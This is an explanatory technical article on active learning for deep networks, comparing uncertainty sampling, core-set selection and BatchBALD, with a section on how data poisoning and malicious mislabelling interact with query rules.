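# Why uncertainty-based and single-query active learning can fail on deep networks and poisoned data

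## How active learning chooses examples, and what can go wrong

Active learning is a way of training machine-learning models in which the learner chooses which unlabelled examples people should label. It suits problems where raw data is cheap but labels are expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites a figure that annotating the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio can take nearly seven hours. If some examples improve a model more than others, labelling those should give a better model for the same money. The baseline is random sampling, which picks examples uniformly at random. It needs almost no computation, so a more complex method has to outperform it to be worth using.

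Researchers developed the classic methods on small statistical models, years before deep neural networks (models with many layers of adjustable weights) became the dominant approach to image recognition. The move to deep networks raised the questions of whether the classic methods still beat random sampling and whether an attacker who can slip examples into the unlabelled data can exploit how these methods choose examples.

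### The loop

The usual setting has a small set of labelled examples and a large pool, the collection of unlabelled examples from which the learner chooses. Training then goes round in a loop:

1. Train a model on the labelled set.
2. Apply the model to the pool, and use a query rule to pick one or more examples.
3. Have people label the picked examples. (Papers often call the annotator an "oracle", which rather assumes that the answers are right.)
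4. Move those examples into the labelled set and go back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model is good enough or when the label budget, the number of examples that people may label, runs out. Active learning differs from ordinary supervised training only in its query rule, which papers also call an acquisition function. The rule chooses examples before their labels are known, so it relies on the inputs and the current model's predictions.

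A toy problem in Settles's survey illustrates how much a good query rule could reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the examples are points on a line, with every point below some unknown threshold in class 0 and every point above it in class 1. A learner that labels random points needs on the order of 1/ε labels to bring its error rate below ε. A learner that can choose its points can run a binary search, repeatedly labeling the middle point and ruling out half the remaining line. That takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels. With 1,000 points in the pool, ten labels are enough to infer the other 990. The problem is one-dimensional, noise-free and perfectly separable by a threshold, none of which is true of real data.

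Uncertainty sampling applies the idea to real data by querying the examples on which the current model's predictions are least confident. On the line, if the model puts its threshold halfway between the nearest labelled 0 and the nearest labelled 1, its predictions are least confident in the middle of that gap, so uncertainty sampling reproduces the binary search.

The name "uncertainty sampling" comes from *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). Lewis and Gale, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, were sorting news stories into categories that might each cover only one story in a thousand. If people label 500 stories at random, there is about a 60% chance that none belongs to a given category, which leaves the classifier no members to learn from. Lewis and Gale instead started with a rough classifier, built from three known members, and used it to pick out stories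 whose class was unclear for people to label.

Even when active learning works, the labelled set it produces is not a random sample of the data. Settles warns that the set is tied to the kind of model used to choose it. The labels may therefore be less useful to someone who later switches to a different kind of model.

### Three scores for uncertainty

"Least confident" can mean several things once there are more than two classes. Take an example x, let p₁ be the probability that the model gives to its most likely class, p₂ the probability of the runner-up, and so on through all K classes. Three scores are in common use:

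- **Least confidence:** 1 − p₁. The rule queries the example with the highest value, the one whose top class has the lowest probability.
- **Margin:** p₁ − p₂. The rule queries the example with the lowest value, where the top two classes are closest together.
- **Entropy:** −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K), counting a class with probability zero as zero. The rule queries the example with the highest value, where the probability is most spread out.

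With two classes the three scores always agree, because each picks the example whose probability is nearest to one half. With three classes they can part ways. Suppose the pool holds one example with predicted probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3):

| Score | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Example queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence (highest wins) | 0.5 | 0.6 | second |
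| Margin (lowest wins) | 0 | 0.1 | first |
| Entropy, natural logarithm (highest wins) | 0.69 | 1.09 | second |

Suppose a model's prediction for one example is a tie between two classes with the third ruled out, while its prediction for another is spread across all three classes with one slightly ahead. The margin score selects the first example because it compares only the top two probabilities. Entropy selects the second because ruling out a class makes the first prediction less uncertain. Least confidence also selects the second, but only because its top probability is lower.

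The gap grows with the number of classes. Suppose a model with 41 classes gives 0.6 to one class and 0.01 to each of the other forty. The top class leads by a margin of 0.59, but the forty small probabilities together raise the entropy to about 2.15, three times that of an even split between two classes. An entropy rule would query this example before the even split, while margin and least confidence would both query the even split first. Settles suggests entropy when the aim is good probabilities, and margin or least confidence when the aim is fewer wrong classifications. "Uncertainty sampling" therefore covers rules that may send quite different examples for labelling, and a result for one score does not automatically hold for the others.

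All three scores also rely on the model's probabilities being accurate. Lewis and Gale saw from the start that it is difficult to get the usable confidence measures the rule needs from a classifier trained on very few examples. They also noted that a single classifier tends to understate its true uncertainty. The model can be confidently wrong about a whole region of the data, and the rule will then not choose examples from that region.

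Small models met these demands fairly well. A support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, does not need probabilities. The rule queries the pool example nearest to the boundary. In the linear case, the boundary depends only on the labelled examples at or inside the edge of the gap, so a single new label near the boundary can move it noticeably. Retraining also takes little computation. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, could therefore use the textbook setup, a linear support vector machine retrained after every label.

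### One query at a time, or a batch

That textbook method is single-query active learning, which labels one example, retrains the model, and then chooses the next. This lets each choice use everything learned from the labels before it. Lewis and Gale wrote that the number of examples per round would ideally be one, but allowed larger numbers where scoring and selection take a lot of computation.

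*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) gives two reasons why choosing one example at a time is hard with deep networks, such as convolutional networks, the kind most used for images in this literature. One label is likely to have no statistically significant effect on the model's accuracy, and every round requires training the network in full.

Sener and Savarese assert the point about small effects more than they demonstrate it, but later work on a related problem supports it. Training data attribution tries to trace a model's predictions back to particular training examples. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, observed that the influence of a single example is often lost in noise from the random starting weights and the random grouping of examples during training. Mlodozeniec,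 Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, also start from the fact that two training runs on identical data can yield different models. So when a model is retrained with one new label, the change in its predictions may come more from this randomness than from the label, and the randomness can then affect which example is queried next.

This argument implies only that retraining after each label brings very little benefit, not that a hundred labels chosen one at a time are worse than a hundred chosen together.

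The cost of that retraining is simple arithmetic. With a label budget of B and batches of b examples, the loop runs B/b times, so the total cost is

B × (cost of one label) + (B/b) × (cost of one training run).

For a fixed number of labels, total training time falls in proportion to the batch size. If a network trains in an hour and the budget is 10,000 labels, single queries would need 10,000 hours of training, or well over a year, while batches of 1,000 would need ten hours. The same applies outside image recognition. In *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a study of models of how materials respond to load, retraining takes up most of the computation, and the number of rounds serves as a proxy for computing time. One way to reduce training time is to start each round from the previous round's weights instead of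 from scratch, as Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. But one round per label remains impractical for a large network and a large budget.

Batch active learning avoids retraining after every label by choosing many examples at once, but those examples can be redundant. The simplest batch rule takes the b examples with the highest uncertainty scores. Suppose the pool contains ten near-copies of the most uncertain image. If one new label is enough to change the model, a single-query learner would label one copy and retrain, and the other nine would probably then rank lower. The simple batch rule scores all ten with the same model and may request labels for all of them. Settles says this overlap is why taking the top scorers often does not work well. Lewis and Gale had already limited the effect of exact duplicates. They took half of each batch from just above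 a probability of 0.5 and half from just below, so exact duplicates could normally fill no more than half the batch.

Sener and Savarese attribute the classic rules' poor performance on convolutional networks to the same overlap. Their remedy, core-set selection, looks for a batch that represents the rest of the pool well enough for a model trained on it to do nearly as well as one trained on everything. Their diagnosis matters for interpreting other studies, because researchers who report that "single-query" methods fail on deep networks have often filled whole batches using a score designed for one query at a time. Running true single queries is rarely practical. A poor result is therefore evidence against using the score in batches, but it doesn't show how true single queries would have performed.

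### Poisoned examples and malicious labels

So far we have assumed that nobody has tampered with the pool. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to damage or steer the trained model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, NIST (2025), sorts these attacks by aim. An availability attack is meant to make the model useless by lowering its overall performance. A targeted attack is meant to get a few particular inputs misclassified. A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour, so that the model assigns inputs with a chosen pattern to the class the attacker wants but handles other inputs normally.

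The pattern can be something ordinary, such as a pair of glasses on a face, an example Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) give in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. They also note that the attacker has to preserve the model's other behaviour, because a visible loss of accuracy could reveal the attack or stop people from using the model. Checking accuracy on clean data is therefore a natural test for an availability attack but a weak one for a backdoor.

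Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not. For example, the attacker might add a faint pattern to a picture of a frog, which an honest annotator will still correctly label "frog". The harm comes from what the network learns from the pattern. This form of attack fits active learning well because people label examples only after the query rule has picked them, and an outsider who can upload pictures to the pool usually can't control the labels.

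In malicious mislabelling, an annotator, or an attacker who controls one, deliberately gives wrong labels to examples sent for annotation. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish this from ordinary human error by its consistency. In their model, a careless annotator makes mistakes at a fixed rate, spread evenly over the other classes, while a malicious one always labels a chosen class as the same wrong class. These consistent mistakes all push the decision boundary in the same direction, whereas scattered ones partly cancel out.

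An attack can enter the loop before the query rule selects examples, through poison in the pool, or afterward, through a malicious annotator. Poison in the pool must be selected to have any effect, because ordinary supervised training does not use unlabeled examples. An attacker who knows how the rule ranks examples can try to craft poison that ranks high. A malicious annotator can mislabel whatever examples the rule selects. The rule cannot screen out these bad labels because they do not exist yet when it selects the examples, and it can make matters worse by sending the annotator many examples of the targeted class.

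### Measuring how much poison a rule picks up

The poison selection rate directly measures the share of the pool's poisoned examples that the query rule sends for labelling. Zhi and colleagues compute it over the whole active learning run and compare it with the rate under random sampling.

The comparison is necessary because the rate rises with the label budget under any rule. If people label a tenth of the pool, random sampling will on average pick up a tenth of the poison. Dividing the poison selection rate by the fraction of the pool labelled takes this out. Write N for the size of the pool, P for the number of poisoned examples in it, L for the number of examples labelled and S for the number of poisoned examples among those. Then

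(S/P) ÷ (L/N) = (S/L) ÷ (P/N).

The right-hand side is the share of poison among the newly labelled examples divided by its share in the pool. This ratio is the factor by which the query rule concentrates the poison. Random sampling gives 1 on average, and a value below 1 means the rule tends to avoid poison.

If 50 of the 10,000 examples in a pool are poisoned and the budget is 1,000 labels, random sampling would pick about five poisoned examples. A rule that picks 40 has a poison selection rate of 80% and a concentration factor of 8. It raises the poisoned share of the labeled examples from 0.5% to 4% without the attacker adding any more to the pool.

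The factor cannot exceed N/L, which is 10 in this example, and it falls to 1 for every rule once people have labelled the whole pool, so factors measured at different budgets are not directly comparable. It is also noisy when there are few poisoned examples. With fifty in the pool, random sampling could easily pick anywhere from one to nine, which gives a factor of 0.2 to 1.8. The factor measures only exposure to the poison. Testing whether the poison works requires other measurements, such as the share of inputs carrying the backdoor pattern that the finished model puts in the attacker's class.

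### Two claims

Lin and colleagues conclude that, among the classic rules, most single-query ones do worse than random sampling on deep networks, and many uncertainty-based ones do badly under data poisoning. These claims need different evidence. To test the first, an experimenter compares a rule's accuracy with that of random sampling, using clean data and equal label budgets. To test the second, the experimenter needs an attacker with stated powers, and has to measure both how much poisoned data the rule selects and how that data affects the model.

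Either problem could occur without the other. A rule might comfortably beat random sampling on clean images and still select most of the poisoned examples an attacker wants in the training set. Fixing one problem also may not fix the other. A batch rule that avoids near-copies addresses wasted labels, but an attacker can get around it by making every poisoned example different.

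## Core-set selection for convolutional networks

Before proposing core-set selection, Sener and Savarese tested whether the classic rules do worse than random sampling on deep networks. They trained VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, on three collections of small colour images: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred narrower classes, and SVHN, which contains digits from photographs of house numbers. Each run began with a random labelled set, and they retrained the network from scratch after each batch of new labels. They averaged the accuracies over five random starting sets.

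Sener and Savarese tried several forms of uncertainty sampling. The plain form used the network's output probabilities directly and ranked images by entropy, by least confidence (which they called "variation ratio") or by BALD, which estimates how much a label would reveal about the network's weights. The three scores did about equally well, so they plotted only the best one for each dataset. Another form used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs an image through the network several times with different units switched off at random. Predictions that vary a lot between runs indicate high uncertainty, even if any single run gives one class a high probability.

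The most generous test used an "oracle", which here means a query rule that knew the true label of every image in the pool, not an annotator. It drew images with probability proportional to the current model's loss on them. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the model gives the right label a low probability.

Random sampling beat all of these. Monte Carlo dropout and the oracle both improved on the plain scores but did worse than random sampling. Core-set selection came first on all three datasets. Sener and Savarese give the accuracies only as curves. When they repeated the comparison with a network that also learns from the unlabelled images, core-set selection led by more. They attribute this to better features, because their method depends on distances between images and so gains when the network places similar images close together.

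### Are the queries too alike?

The oracle chose points using their true losses and still did poorly, so unreliable probabilities from deep networks are probably not the only reason uncertainty sampling failed. Sener and Savarese attribute the failure to overlap within the batch, which they call correlation.

The direct evidence is a tSNE plot, a two-dimensional drawing of high-dimensional data designed to keep close neighbours close. It shows a CIFAR dataset and marks the 1,000 images already labelled and the next 1,000 that each method chose. The oracle's choices leave large areas empty, while core-set selection's are spread evenly.

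That only partly supports the diagnosis. The plot compares the oracle with core-set selection, but not with random sampling or the ordinary uncertainty rules. Core-set selection is also designed to spread its choices over the network's features, so they are almost certain to look evenly spread in a plot of those features. Finally, the plot shows that the oracle's choices cluster, but not that the clustering lowers accuracy.

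Some high-loss images lie where classes overlap, so even a perfect model could not predict their labels. This might also make them poor training material. *Improving Greedy Core-Set Configurations for Active Learning with Uncertainty-Scaled Distances* (Li and Rudzicz, 2022) gives a toy example in which a least-confidence rule uses most of its labels in the noisy region between clusters and does worse than random sampling. Smaller batches should fix the problem if it comes from overlap within a batch, but if it comes from noisy regions, a learner that queries one example at a time would still waste labels there. Varying the batch size can therefore help to distinguish the two explanations, and Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz later ran such an experiment, described below.

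### From expected loss to covering radius

Sener and Savarese derive their own method from a bound on the model's expected loss on new images. They split that loss into three terms:

expected loss on new images ≤ generalisation error + training error + core-set loss.

The generalisation error is the gap between the average loss on new images and the average loss on the whole dataset, including unlabelled images. The training error is the average loss on the labelled images. The core-set loss is the gap between the average loss on the whole dataset and the training error. If a model's average loss is 0 on its labelled images, 0.30 on the whole dataset and 0.32 on new images, the three terms are 0.02, 0 and 0.30. The inequality holds for any model because it only adds and subtracts the same averages.

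Convolutional networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly and generalise well from large datasets. Sener and Savarese therefore treat the first two terms as small and aim to reduce the core-set loss. Computing this loss requires the missing labels, so they bound it using the covering radius δ (the largest distance from any example to its nearest labelled one), which can be computed without them.

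The bound requires nearby images to behave alike. A function is Lipschitz with constant λ if moving its input by a distance d changes its value by at most λd. The theorem assumes that:

- for any fixed label, the model's loss is Lipschitz in the image, with constant λ₁, and never exceeds some maximum M;
- the probability that an image belongs to a given class is Lipschitz too, with constant λ₂;
- the model has zero loss on every labelled example.

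With K classes and n examples in the dataset, the theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

core-set loss ≤ δ(λ₁ + λ₂MK) + M√(log(1/γ) / 2n).

The proof compares each unlabelled image with a labelled neighbour at most δ away. The expected loss on the unlabelled image is the sum, over all classes, of the probability of each class times the loss if that class is the right one. The proof first replaces the image's class probabilities with its neighbour's. Each of the K probabilities changes by at most λ₂δ and multiplies a loss of at most M, so this step adds at most λ₂MKδ. The proof then replaces the image's losses with its neighbour's, which adds at most λ₁δ. The remaining term is the neighbour's own expected loss, which the proof takes to be zero. The square-root term accounts for randomness in the images' labels and is only about 0.005 for 50,000 images, M = 1 and γ = 0.05.

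The bound does not depend on the number of labels. A new label improves it only by reducing the covering radius, so the best batch by this standard is the one that leaves the smallest radius. The real loss can fall while the radius, and therefore the bound, stays the same.

*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) shows that assuming zero training loss is not enough when labels are partly random. Suppose every image has an even chance of belonging to either of two classes, whatever it looks like, and a model trained on one labelled image predicts that label everywhere. If the loss only measures whether each prediction is right or wrong, the training loss is zero. Neither the loss nor the class probabilities vary from image to image, so λ₁ and λ₂ are also zero. The bound is then close to zero, but the model is wrong on about half the dataset. The proof needs the stronger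 condition that the loss at a labelled image is zero for every label the image could have had. This is reasonable for a clear photograph of a frog, but less so for a blurred one that annotators would disagree about.

The link to real networks is even weaker. To show that the loss of a convolutional network is Lipschitz, Sener and Savarese define the loss as the Euclidean distance between the predicted and true class probabilities, but they trained their networks with the more common cross-entropy loss. Their Lipschitz constant includes α raised to the number of layers, where α is the largest total weight going into any one unit. With α = 2 and 16 layers, this factor is 65,536. They argue that one can make α arbitrarily small without changing the predicted labels, but smaller weights also push the predicted probabilities towards an even split, so the training loss is no longer zero.

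The part of the constant that comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, also contains an error. The paper's formula, √(K − 1)/K, gives 0.3 for ten classes, but the softmax can change at a rate of 0.5 when two classes each have probability one half. The theorem still holds because it requires only some finite constant.

### Choosing the batch

Finding the b examples that leave the smallest covering radius is the k-center problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Sener and Savarese start from a greedy method:

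1. For every unlabelled example, find the distance to the nearest labelled one.
2. Pick the example for which this distance is largest, and treat it as labelled.
3. Repeat until the batch is full.

The method uses only distances, so nobody has to supply labels between picks. Sener and Savarese measure distances between activations of the network's last fully connected layer rather than between pixels. Equilbey's version of the theorem allows this because it holds for any measure of distance, provided both Lipschitz constants hold for that same measure.

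Take examples on a line. The point 0 already has a label, the pool holds 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and the budget is two labels. Greedy selection takes 10 first, because it is farthest from 0. The point 5 is now 5 away from its nearest label, farther than any other, so it comes next. Uncertainty sampling with a decision boundary at 5.5 would take 5 and 6 instead. Each entry in the table is the distance from a point to its nearest label:

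| Point | Only 0 labelled | Greedy adds 10 | Greedy adds 5 | Uncertainty sampling adds 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Covering radius** | **10** | **5** | **2** | **4** |

Greedy selection ends with half the radius that uncertainty sampling does, but which batch gives the better classifier depends on where the true boundaries lie. If the true boundary is between 5 and 6, uncertainty sampling locates it as precisely as the pool allows, while greedy selection only narrows it to between 5 and 10. If there is a second boundary near 10, only greedy selection will find it.

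The radius of 2 is the best possible here, but greedy selection does not always find the best. With a budget of one, it selects 10 and leaves a radius of 5, whereas selecting 6 would leave a radius of 4. Still, its radius is never more than twice the optimum, a guarantee that *A Weighted K-Center Algorithm for Data Subset Selection* (2023) credits to a 1985 paper by Teofilo Gonzalez.

Greedy selection leaves a radius at most twice the smallest possible. Suppose it adds b points and leaves a radius r, while the best possible batch of b points leaves a radius R. Take the b greedy points together with the point that is then farthest from its nearest labeled point. These b + 1 points are all at least r away from the starting labeled points and from one another, because greedy selection always takes the farthest point and the remaining distances can only shrink. If a starting labeled point lies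 within R of one of them, then r is at most R. Otherwise the b members of the best batch have to cover all b + 1 points, so two of the b + 1 points lie within R of the same member. Those two are at most 2R apart, so r is at most 2R.

Sener and Savarese improve on the greedy batch with an exact solver, which checks whether any batch of the right size can cover the data within a given radius. A binary search finds the smallest radius that works, between half the greedy radius and the full greedy radius. The solver is also allowed to leave a few outliers uncovered. On the line, ignoring the point at 10 would allow labels at 2 and 5 with a radius of 1. In the experiments, the solver could ignore one in ten thousand unlabelled images, or four out of 40,000.

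### How long it takes

Sener and Savarese timed core-set selection on a desktop processor, choosing 5,000 images to label when 10,000 already had labels. Computing the distances took 104 seconds, greedy selection 2 seconds and the exact solver 244 seconds. These times add up to 350 seconds, although their table gives a total of 360. On CIFAR-100 the exact solver raised accuracy a little, but greedy selection alone still beat the competing rules, so someone short of time could skip the solver.

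Others report similar or shorter times. *Variational Adversarial Active Learning* (Sinha, Ebrahimi and Darrell, 2019) reports 75 seconds for a core-set batch on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, against 81 seconds for Monte Carlo dropout and a few milliseconds for random sampling. A greedy variant by Li and Rudzicz took 25 to 50 seconds. These times are short compared with training a network from scratch in every round. The computation does grow quickly with the number of images, since a full table of distances has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images and about 1.4 trillion for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Greedy selection can avoid the table by storing only each image's distance to its nearest labeled image and updating it after every pick.

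### A replication that disagrees

Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, repeated the comparison while testing their own method. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 10 to 10,000 images and averaged results over 20 runs, compared with Sener and Savarese's five.

Uncertainty sampling beat random sampling throughout, even with batches of 10,000 images. With batches of 10 or 100 digits, the uncertainty rules performed best, and core-set selection did about as well as random sampling at the very small batch sizes. With batches of thousands of CIFAR-10 images, core-set selection and uncertainty sampling performed almost equally well, and both clearly beat random sampling.

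Uncertainty sampling lost its advantage over core-set selection as batches grew, which is consistent with the explanation that its queries are correlated and overlap more in larger batches. But it never did worse than random sampling. The comparison across batch sizes is also imperfect, because the smallest batches contained only digits and the largest only CIFAR-10 images.

The replication also undermines an earlier result. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, found that several single-query rules, including uncertainty sampling, did not reliably match random selection on datasets of digits, shoes and handbags, and sketches. They too suspected that correlated queries were the cause. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz read the published code and concluded that the likely cause was a programming error in the entropy rule. Sener and Savarese had not published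 their code for the uncertainty rules, so Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz could not check it and had no good explanation for that disagreement.

The training procedures differed. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz set aside a fifth of the labelled images, kept the version of the network that did best on them, and used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Keeping that version could plausibly make the network's probabilities less overconfident and so improve its uncertainty scores. This is a guess, and it does less to explain why the oracle did badly, since the oracle used the true labels and could therefore detect confident predictions that were wrong.

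Results on larger datasets better support the original finding. Sinha and colleagues began with 10% of the training images labelled and added another 5% in each round. On both ImageNet and Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, core-set selection did better than random sampling and Monte Carlo dropout did worse. Core-set selection needed about 9,200 labelled images to reach 83.6% accuracy on Caltech-256, while random sampling and Monte Carlo dropout each needed more than 12,200. The ImageNet results come from only two runs.

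Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, also recreated the setup in which Sener and Savarese add 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to a random 5,000. Core-set selection again beat random sampling, but the improvement was no longer significant when they reduced both numbers to 1,000.

The finding that core-set selection beats random sampling with thousands of labels per round has held up well on these image sets, but the finding that uncertainty sampling loses to random sampling has not. On CIFAR-10, where the two studies used the same kind of network, the replication deserves more weight because it has four times as many runs and its code is public. However, it does not cover CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and the results on Caltech-256 and ImageNet suggest that some uncertainty rules fail on harder problems.

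### Where the bound weakens

The bound grows with the number of classes K, and Sener and Savarese use this to explain why their method helped less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. But a looser upper bound on the loss does not imply a higher loss, and the dependence on K is avoidable. K enters the proof because the step that swaps class probabilities allows for the maximum loss M on every class at once. Equilbey shows that if each labelled image has only one possible label, M is needed only when the unlabelled image's class differs from its neighbour's, and K drops out. A simpler explanation for the CIFAR-100 result is that the dataset has a tenth as many images per class, so the network learns less about each class from the same number of labels.

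Sinha and colleagues cite the same theory to explain why their method's lead over core-set selection grew as the number of classes rose from 10 to 100 to 256. The method trains a network to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones, then queries the images that the network most confidently classifies as unlabelled. But the images in the 256-class set were also much larger, so the number of classes was not the only thing that changed.

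Equilbey also worked out how small the radius δ must be for the bound to be informative. The loss cannot exceed M, so the bound is informative only when it is below M. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two examples of different classes. If every example has one definite label, some class probability changes from 0 to 1 across that distance, so λ₂ is at least 1/Δ. The bound is then at least δMK/Δ, which is below M only if δ is smaller than Δ/K.

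For 2,000 MNIST images compared pixel by pixel, Δ is 3.78, so with ten classes the radius must be below 0.38. The two most similar images are 1.45 apart, so the radius gets that small only once people have labelled all 2,000. Removing K relaxes the requirement to a radius below 3.78, which greedy selection reached after labelling about 90% of the images. By then, copying the label of the nearest labelled image already gives the right answer for every image in the pool. In Equilbey's runs on images with fixed features, the original bound was always above 10, although the loss could not exceed 1.

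A bound can rank batches correctly even when it is far too high, so Equilbey tested the ranking separately. On MNIST pixels, the batch with the smaller radius tended to have the larger core-set loss. On a smaller set of digits, the radius ranked batches correctly at the larger budgets. These experiments used at most 148 labels and mostly simple linear models, so they do not show how well the radius ranks batches of 5,000 images for VGG-16. However, the results are enough to show that the theorem alone cannot explain why core-set selection works when it does.

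Halving the covering radius takes about four times as many labels in two dimensions, but about a thousand times as many in ten. Distances also become more alike as the dimension grows. If points have independent, normally distributed coordinates, the distance between two random points typically varies by about half its average in two dimensions, but by just over 1% in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image. The farthest image is then hardly farther than the rest, so small chance differences determine which image greedy selection picks. The effect is milder in practice, because the coordinates of real images are far from independent and a network's learned features have more structure than raw pixels.

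Sinha and colleagues suspect this problem in their tests on street scenes, where the task was to label every part of a large image with one of only 19 classes. To reach the same accuracy on one of the two datasets, their method needed 743 labelled images, core-set selection about 890 and random sampling 960.

Whether core-set selection is more accurate than random sampling can depend on how it measures distance. Equilbey found it less accurate on MNIST when it measured distance using pixels or features learned without labels. When a small network relearned the features in each round, it was more accurate than random sampling at every budget.

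Isolated points are a problem for core-set selection because the covering radius is a maximum, so a single distant example can determine it. In the example on the line, greedy selection with a budget of one labels 10, although no other point is near it. The distances from the points to their nearest labelled points then total 12, whereas labelling 6 would reduce the total to 8. Yehuda and colleagues illustrated the same problem with 600 points in a plane, where core-set selection with five labels chose only outliers. An attacker could try to exploit this by planting poisoned examples far from the rest.

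Sener and Savarese's allowance for outliers does little to keep core-set selection from over-representing sparse regions, since it excuses only about four images. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz point out that this over-representation may sometimes help, and Sener and Savarese saw it as a strength. Sener and Savarese had also tried a clustering method that picks central examples, and it did poorly. They explained that a random starting set already covers the dense regions well, so the model mostly has the tails left to learn. Equilbey found the opposite with small budgets. Greedy k-medoids, which reduces the average distance to the nearest labelled image instead of the largest, beat random sampling on both image sets under every distance measure tried, while core-set selection on MNIST often left the average image farther from a labelled one than random sampling did. The two results are compatible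 if central examples are worth labelling early on but lose their value once thousands of labels cover the dense regions.

Later methods define good coverage differently. Yehuda and colleagues fix the radius and cover as many examples as possible, which leaves isolated points for last. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) replaces the cutoff at that radius with coverage that decreases gradually with distance, so the result depends less on choosing the radius well.

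Sener and Savarese left open how to add uncertainty to their method. Li and Rudzicz multiply each unlabelled image's distance by one minus the model's top probability, so that distant images are no longer prioritised if the model is confident about them. They also compare several candidate batches and keep the one on which the model is least confident. With 5,000 labels per round, their method outperformed greedy core-set selection on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. *A Weighted K-Center Algorithm for Data Subset Selection* adds a margin score to the k-center objective and gives a greedy method guaranteed to come within a factor of three of the optimum for this combined objective. BADGE, another batch method, combines uncertainty and diversity by choosing examples with varied loss gradients.

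## Near-duplicate images and the BatchBALD method

Sener and Savarese blamed correlated queries for the failure of uncertainty sampling, but they did not control how many similar images their pools contained. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) controlled this by copying every image in a dataset. If overlap within a batch causes the failure, extra copies should hurt a query rule that ignores overlap but not one that accounts for it.

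### What BALD measures

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is the rule that ignores overlap. It queries the image whose label would reveal the most about the model's weights. This requires a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single best set. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) approximated such a model with Monte Carlo dropout, treating each pass through the network as a draw from that distribution.

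Write ω for the weights, y for the unknown label and H for entropy. The BALD score is the mutual information between y and ω:

BALD = H(y) − average over ω of H(y | ω).

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose there are two equally likely draws of the weights. If one gives an image the probabilities (1, 0) and the other gives it (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the second term is zero and the score is 0.69. If both draws give a second image (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. Plain entropy ranks the two images equally, although only the first image's label would show which draw is right.

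Gal and colleagues tested BALD on MNIST, starting with 20 labelled digits and adding the ten highest-scoring images in each round. BALD reached 5% error with 335 labels, compared with 355 for the entropy rule and 835 for random sampling. So a score designed for one query at a time can still work well in small batches.

### Counting the same information twice

Taking the top b images maximises the sum of their separate scores. BatchBALD instead scores the batch as a whole:

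joint score = H(y₁, …, y_b) − average over ω of H(y₁, …, y_b | ω).

Once the weights are fixed, the model treats the labels as independent, so the second term is the sum of the images' separate second terms. The first term, the joint entropy of the labels, is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and it is less than that sum when some labels help to predict others. Adding up the BALD scores therefore counts this shared information more than once.

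Take an image A that scores 0.6 nats, an exact copy of it, and an unrelated image B that scores 0.3. Assume that labels are noise-free, so that the weights determine every label. The label of A then also gives the label of its copy:

| Batch | Sum of BALD scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| A and its copy | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Top scoring picks A and its copy, while BatchBALD picks A and B.

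Scoring every possible batch would take too long, so BatchBALD builds one greedily, starting with the highest-scoring image and repeatedly adding the image that raises the joint score most. In the example, the copy would add nothing after A, and B would add 0.3. BatchBALD needs no new labels between picks, because the score averages over the labels the chosen images might have. Each new image adds less as the batch grows, so the greedy batch is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible joint score. This does not guarantee the accuracy of the trained model.

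When labels are noisy, BatchBALD can still treat a copy as useful. Suppose two equally likely draws of the weights give an image an 80% and a 20% chance of being in class 1. One label provides 0.19 nats of information about the weights. An independent label for a copy provides another 0.13, because the first label could have been a fluke. BatchBALD would therefore choose the copy over an unrelated image scoring 0.1, even though a real annotator would probably give the copy the same label again.

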